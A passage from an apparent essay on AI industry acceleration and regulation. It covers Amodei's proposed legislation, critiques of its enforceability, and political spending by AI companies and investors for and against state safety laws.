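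Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. This isn't exactly hypocrisy, because he had said that the whole industry, including Anthropic, was accelerating and that companies should slow down together. But his essay had not yet slowed Anthropic by any amount that METR could measure.

### Money and the law

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei wrote that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, and thinks that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI, by contrast, wants a federal law to replace state laws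 on the same risks.

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's list but doubts that it would have "teeth". A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and he notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework, separate from its own policy, to comply with California's law.

The companies and their leaders are also spending money to influence the politicians who would pass such a law. Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

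Brockman is spending his own money, and OpenAI publicly supports New York's law. Still, voters who heard that OpenAI wanted democratic processes to decide about AI might be surprised that its co-founder is paying for advertisements against one of the few legislators who had tried to regulate AI. Anthropic donated to a cause it believes in, but the rules it favours would also burden its competitors.

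Political spending may achieve less than the donors hope. In Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, from October 2025, Shakeel Hashim compared these groups with Fairshake, which spent heavily for the cryptocurrency industry, and argued that there was only weak evidence it had swung elections. He thought its influence came largely from marketing, since politicians believed it could defeat them. That belief may be enough to delay legislation. When Amodei published his outline in November, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, and a company that abandoned the White House accord would have faced no legal penalty.
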